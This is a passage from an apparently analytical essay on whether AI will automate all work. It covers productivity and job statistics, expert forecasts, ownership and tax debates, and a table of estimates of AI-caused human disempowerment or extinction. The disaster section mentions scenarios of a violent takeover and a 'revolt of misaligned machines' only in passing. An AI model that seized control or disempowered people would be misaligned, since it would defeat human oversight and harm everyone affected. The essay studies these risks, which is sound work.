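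Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. If machines were already taking over most work, output per hour should be growing much faster.

There is no mass unemployment either. Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* cites official figures showing that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and that pay rose more slowly than prices. But unemployment was only 4 per cent. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, concludes that AI has had little effect on total employment so far, though it may be partly to blame for new graduates' trouble in finding work.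 Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* think AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while firms adopt it, and that new jobs will also appear.

The number of American software engineers is still growing, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared than it would have without AI. The economists' method misses people who left to start their own firms. Mass layoffs because of AI are much rarer than the headlines imply. Since March 2025, companies announcing large layoffs in New York State have had to declare whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said it was, and that company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. Firms may have reasons not to declare AI as a cause, though some may also have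 reasons to blame it in public. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 per cent had made them because of AI already in use.

Robots are further from replacing human workers than software is. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most of them repeat a few movements, such as welding, in places that engineers have arranged around them. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so machines can cope with less predictable surroundings, but a plumber's job is less predictable than driving. Growiec and colleagues think manual workers may even gain for a while, because physical work could take longer to automate than mental work.

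All these figures describe an economy that may be at an early stage of automation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that even solid findings about today's models could soon be out of date.

### When machines might do everything

O'Neill and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of computer scientists, who together gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the same survey, the chance that machines would be able to carry out every occupation did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that even experts have no settled opinion.

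Forecasters also expect general AI much sooner than they used to. On Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020. By April 2026 it was 2032. That date is only for the launch of one system. Full automation would still require firms to adopt it and somebody to build the robots.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute much of the dispute about economic growth to different expectations of what AI will be able to do. Most AI researchers expect machines that match people at everything, and some forecast explosive growth. Most economists don't expect such machines, and they base their lower growth forecasts only on what recent models can do.

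Earlier forecasts of automation give some reason for caution. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, most of those jobs still exist. But few people in 2013 expected machines to write essays and software before they could clean hotel rooms, and *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes a renewed concern that such forecasts understated the range of occupations at risk.

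### Estimates of the chance of disaster

Some people in this debate have quantified their fears, but their estimates are for different events and are easy to confuse.

| Who | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud | Humanity loses most of what it values | 2100 | 70–80% |
| Critch | People gradually cede control to AI, and this ends in extinction | Most likely 2040–2050 | 50% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (median) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
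| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament (median) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| "Superforecasters" in the same tournament (median) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | About 0.4% |

Duvenaud's estimate covers by far the broadest outcome. That outcome could include a world in which everybody is alive and comfortable but nothing they care about has a future, so his estimate contradicts the superforecasters' less directly than it seems to. Critch's estimate directly contradicts theirs because both concern extinction.

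Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. About two-thirds of the computer scientists in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The same person can consistently hold both opinions.

None of these groups is an ideal judge. Duvenaud and Critch study the danger professionally, and people who thought it small would probably have chosen another subject. Superforecasters became known for predicting political events a few months ahead, and they have underestimated AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to doubt their sense of how fast AI improves, but less clearly their view of what people would let it do.

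The estimates also combine all the ways things might go wrong, including a violent takeover. To test the fear of a work-free economy, someone would have to ask how likely people are to lose control permanently if machines do all the work and keep obeying their owners. Davidson comes closest to answering this. He thinks such an outcome is much less likely than either a dictatorship or a revolt of misaligned machines, but he gives only a ratio, not a probability.

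### Where the accounts divide

Acemoglu, Autor, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will replace all human labour, at least in the futures they consider, while Barnett, Trammell and Duvenaud expect it. New industries would provide the best evidence, because old ones keep staff out of habit or because of contracts. The argument about new tasks would be much stronger if a large new industry grew up over the next ten years and hired millions of people, as web design and mobile phones did, and much weaker if AI systems did nearly all of that industry's work from the start.

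On ownership, Barnett and colleagues expect most families to hold enough shares, or to get enough from the state, to live well. Trammell and Patel expect a small group of heirs to own almost everything unless governments intervene. Kulveit and colleagues fear that ownership may no longer give people much control. The optimistic view would become more plausible if a large country passed a law giving every citizen a share in its AI companies that they could not sell, and the pessimistic view would if a law allowed AI systems to own property in their own name.

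Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions have plenty of time to adapt. Jason Draho, an investment strategist at the bank UBS, said in a Hindustan Times article that political resistance will start to build if workers' share of income keeps falling sharply. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to weaken any such resistance. The tax system offers a fairly clear test. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from the main rules. If governments ended that exemption and raised the rate as wages shrank, it would be good evidence that they can act together to tax capital. If the agreement collapsed while AI profits soared, Trammell and Patel's tax would look hopeless.

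The moderate accounts mostly assume that people can undo their mistakes, as a parliament can by repealing a bad tax law. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, people eventually lose that ability, while Jedlička expects them to resist before then. Trammell and Patel are less hopeful about this than their tax proposals suggest. Today someone who wastes an inheritance can earn money, but in a world without wages neither she nor her children could ever recover it, and a country that let its capital go abroad might be in the same position.

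Cases in which people have gone back to older methods are therefore worth watching for. In 2023 Sweden's government began paying schools to buy printed textbooks again, after years of moving lessons onto screens. That was easy because teachers still knew how to use books and no rival gained from Sweden's choice. A country that took AI out of its army or tax office after a bad experience, and kept it out for ten years while its neighbours kept using it, would be much better evidence that automation can be reversed.
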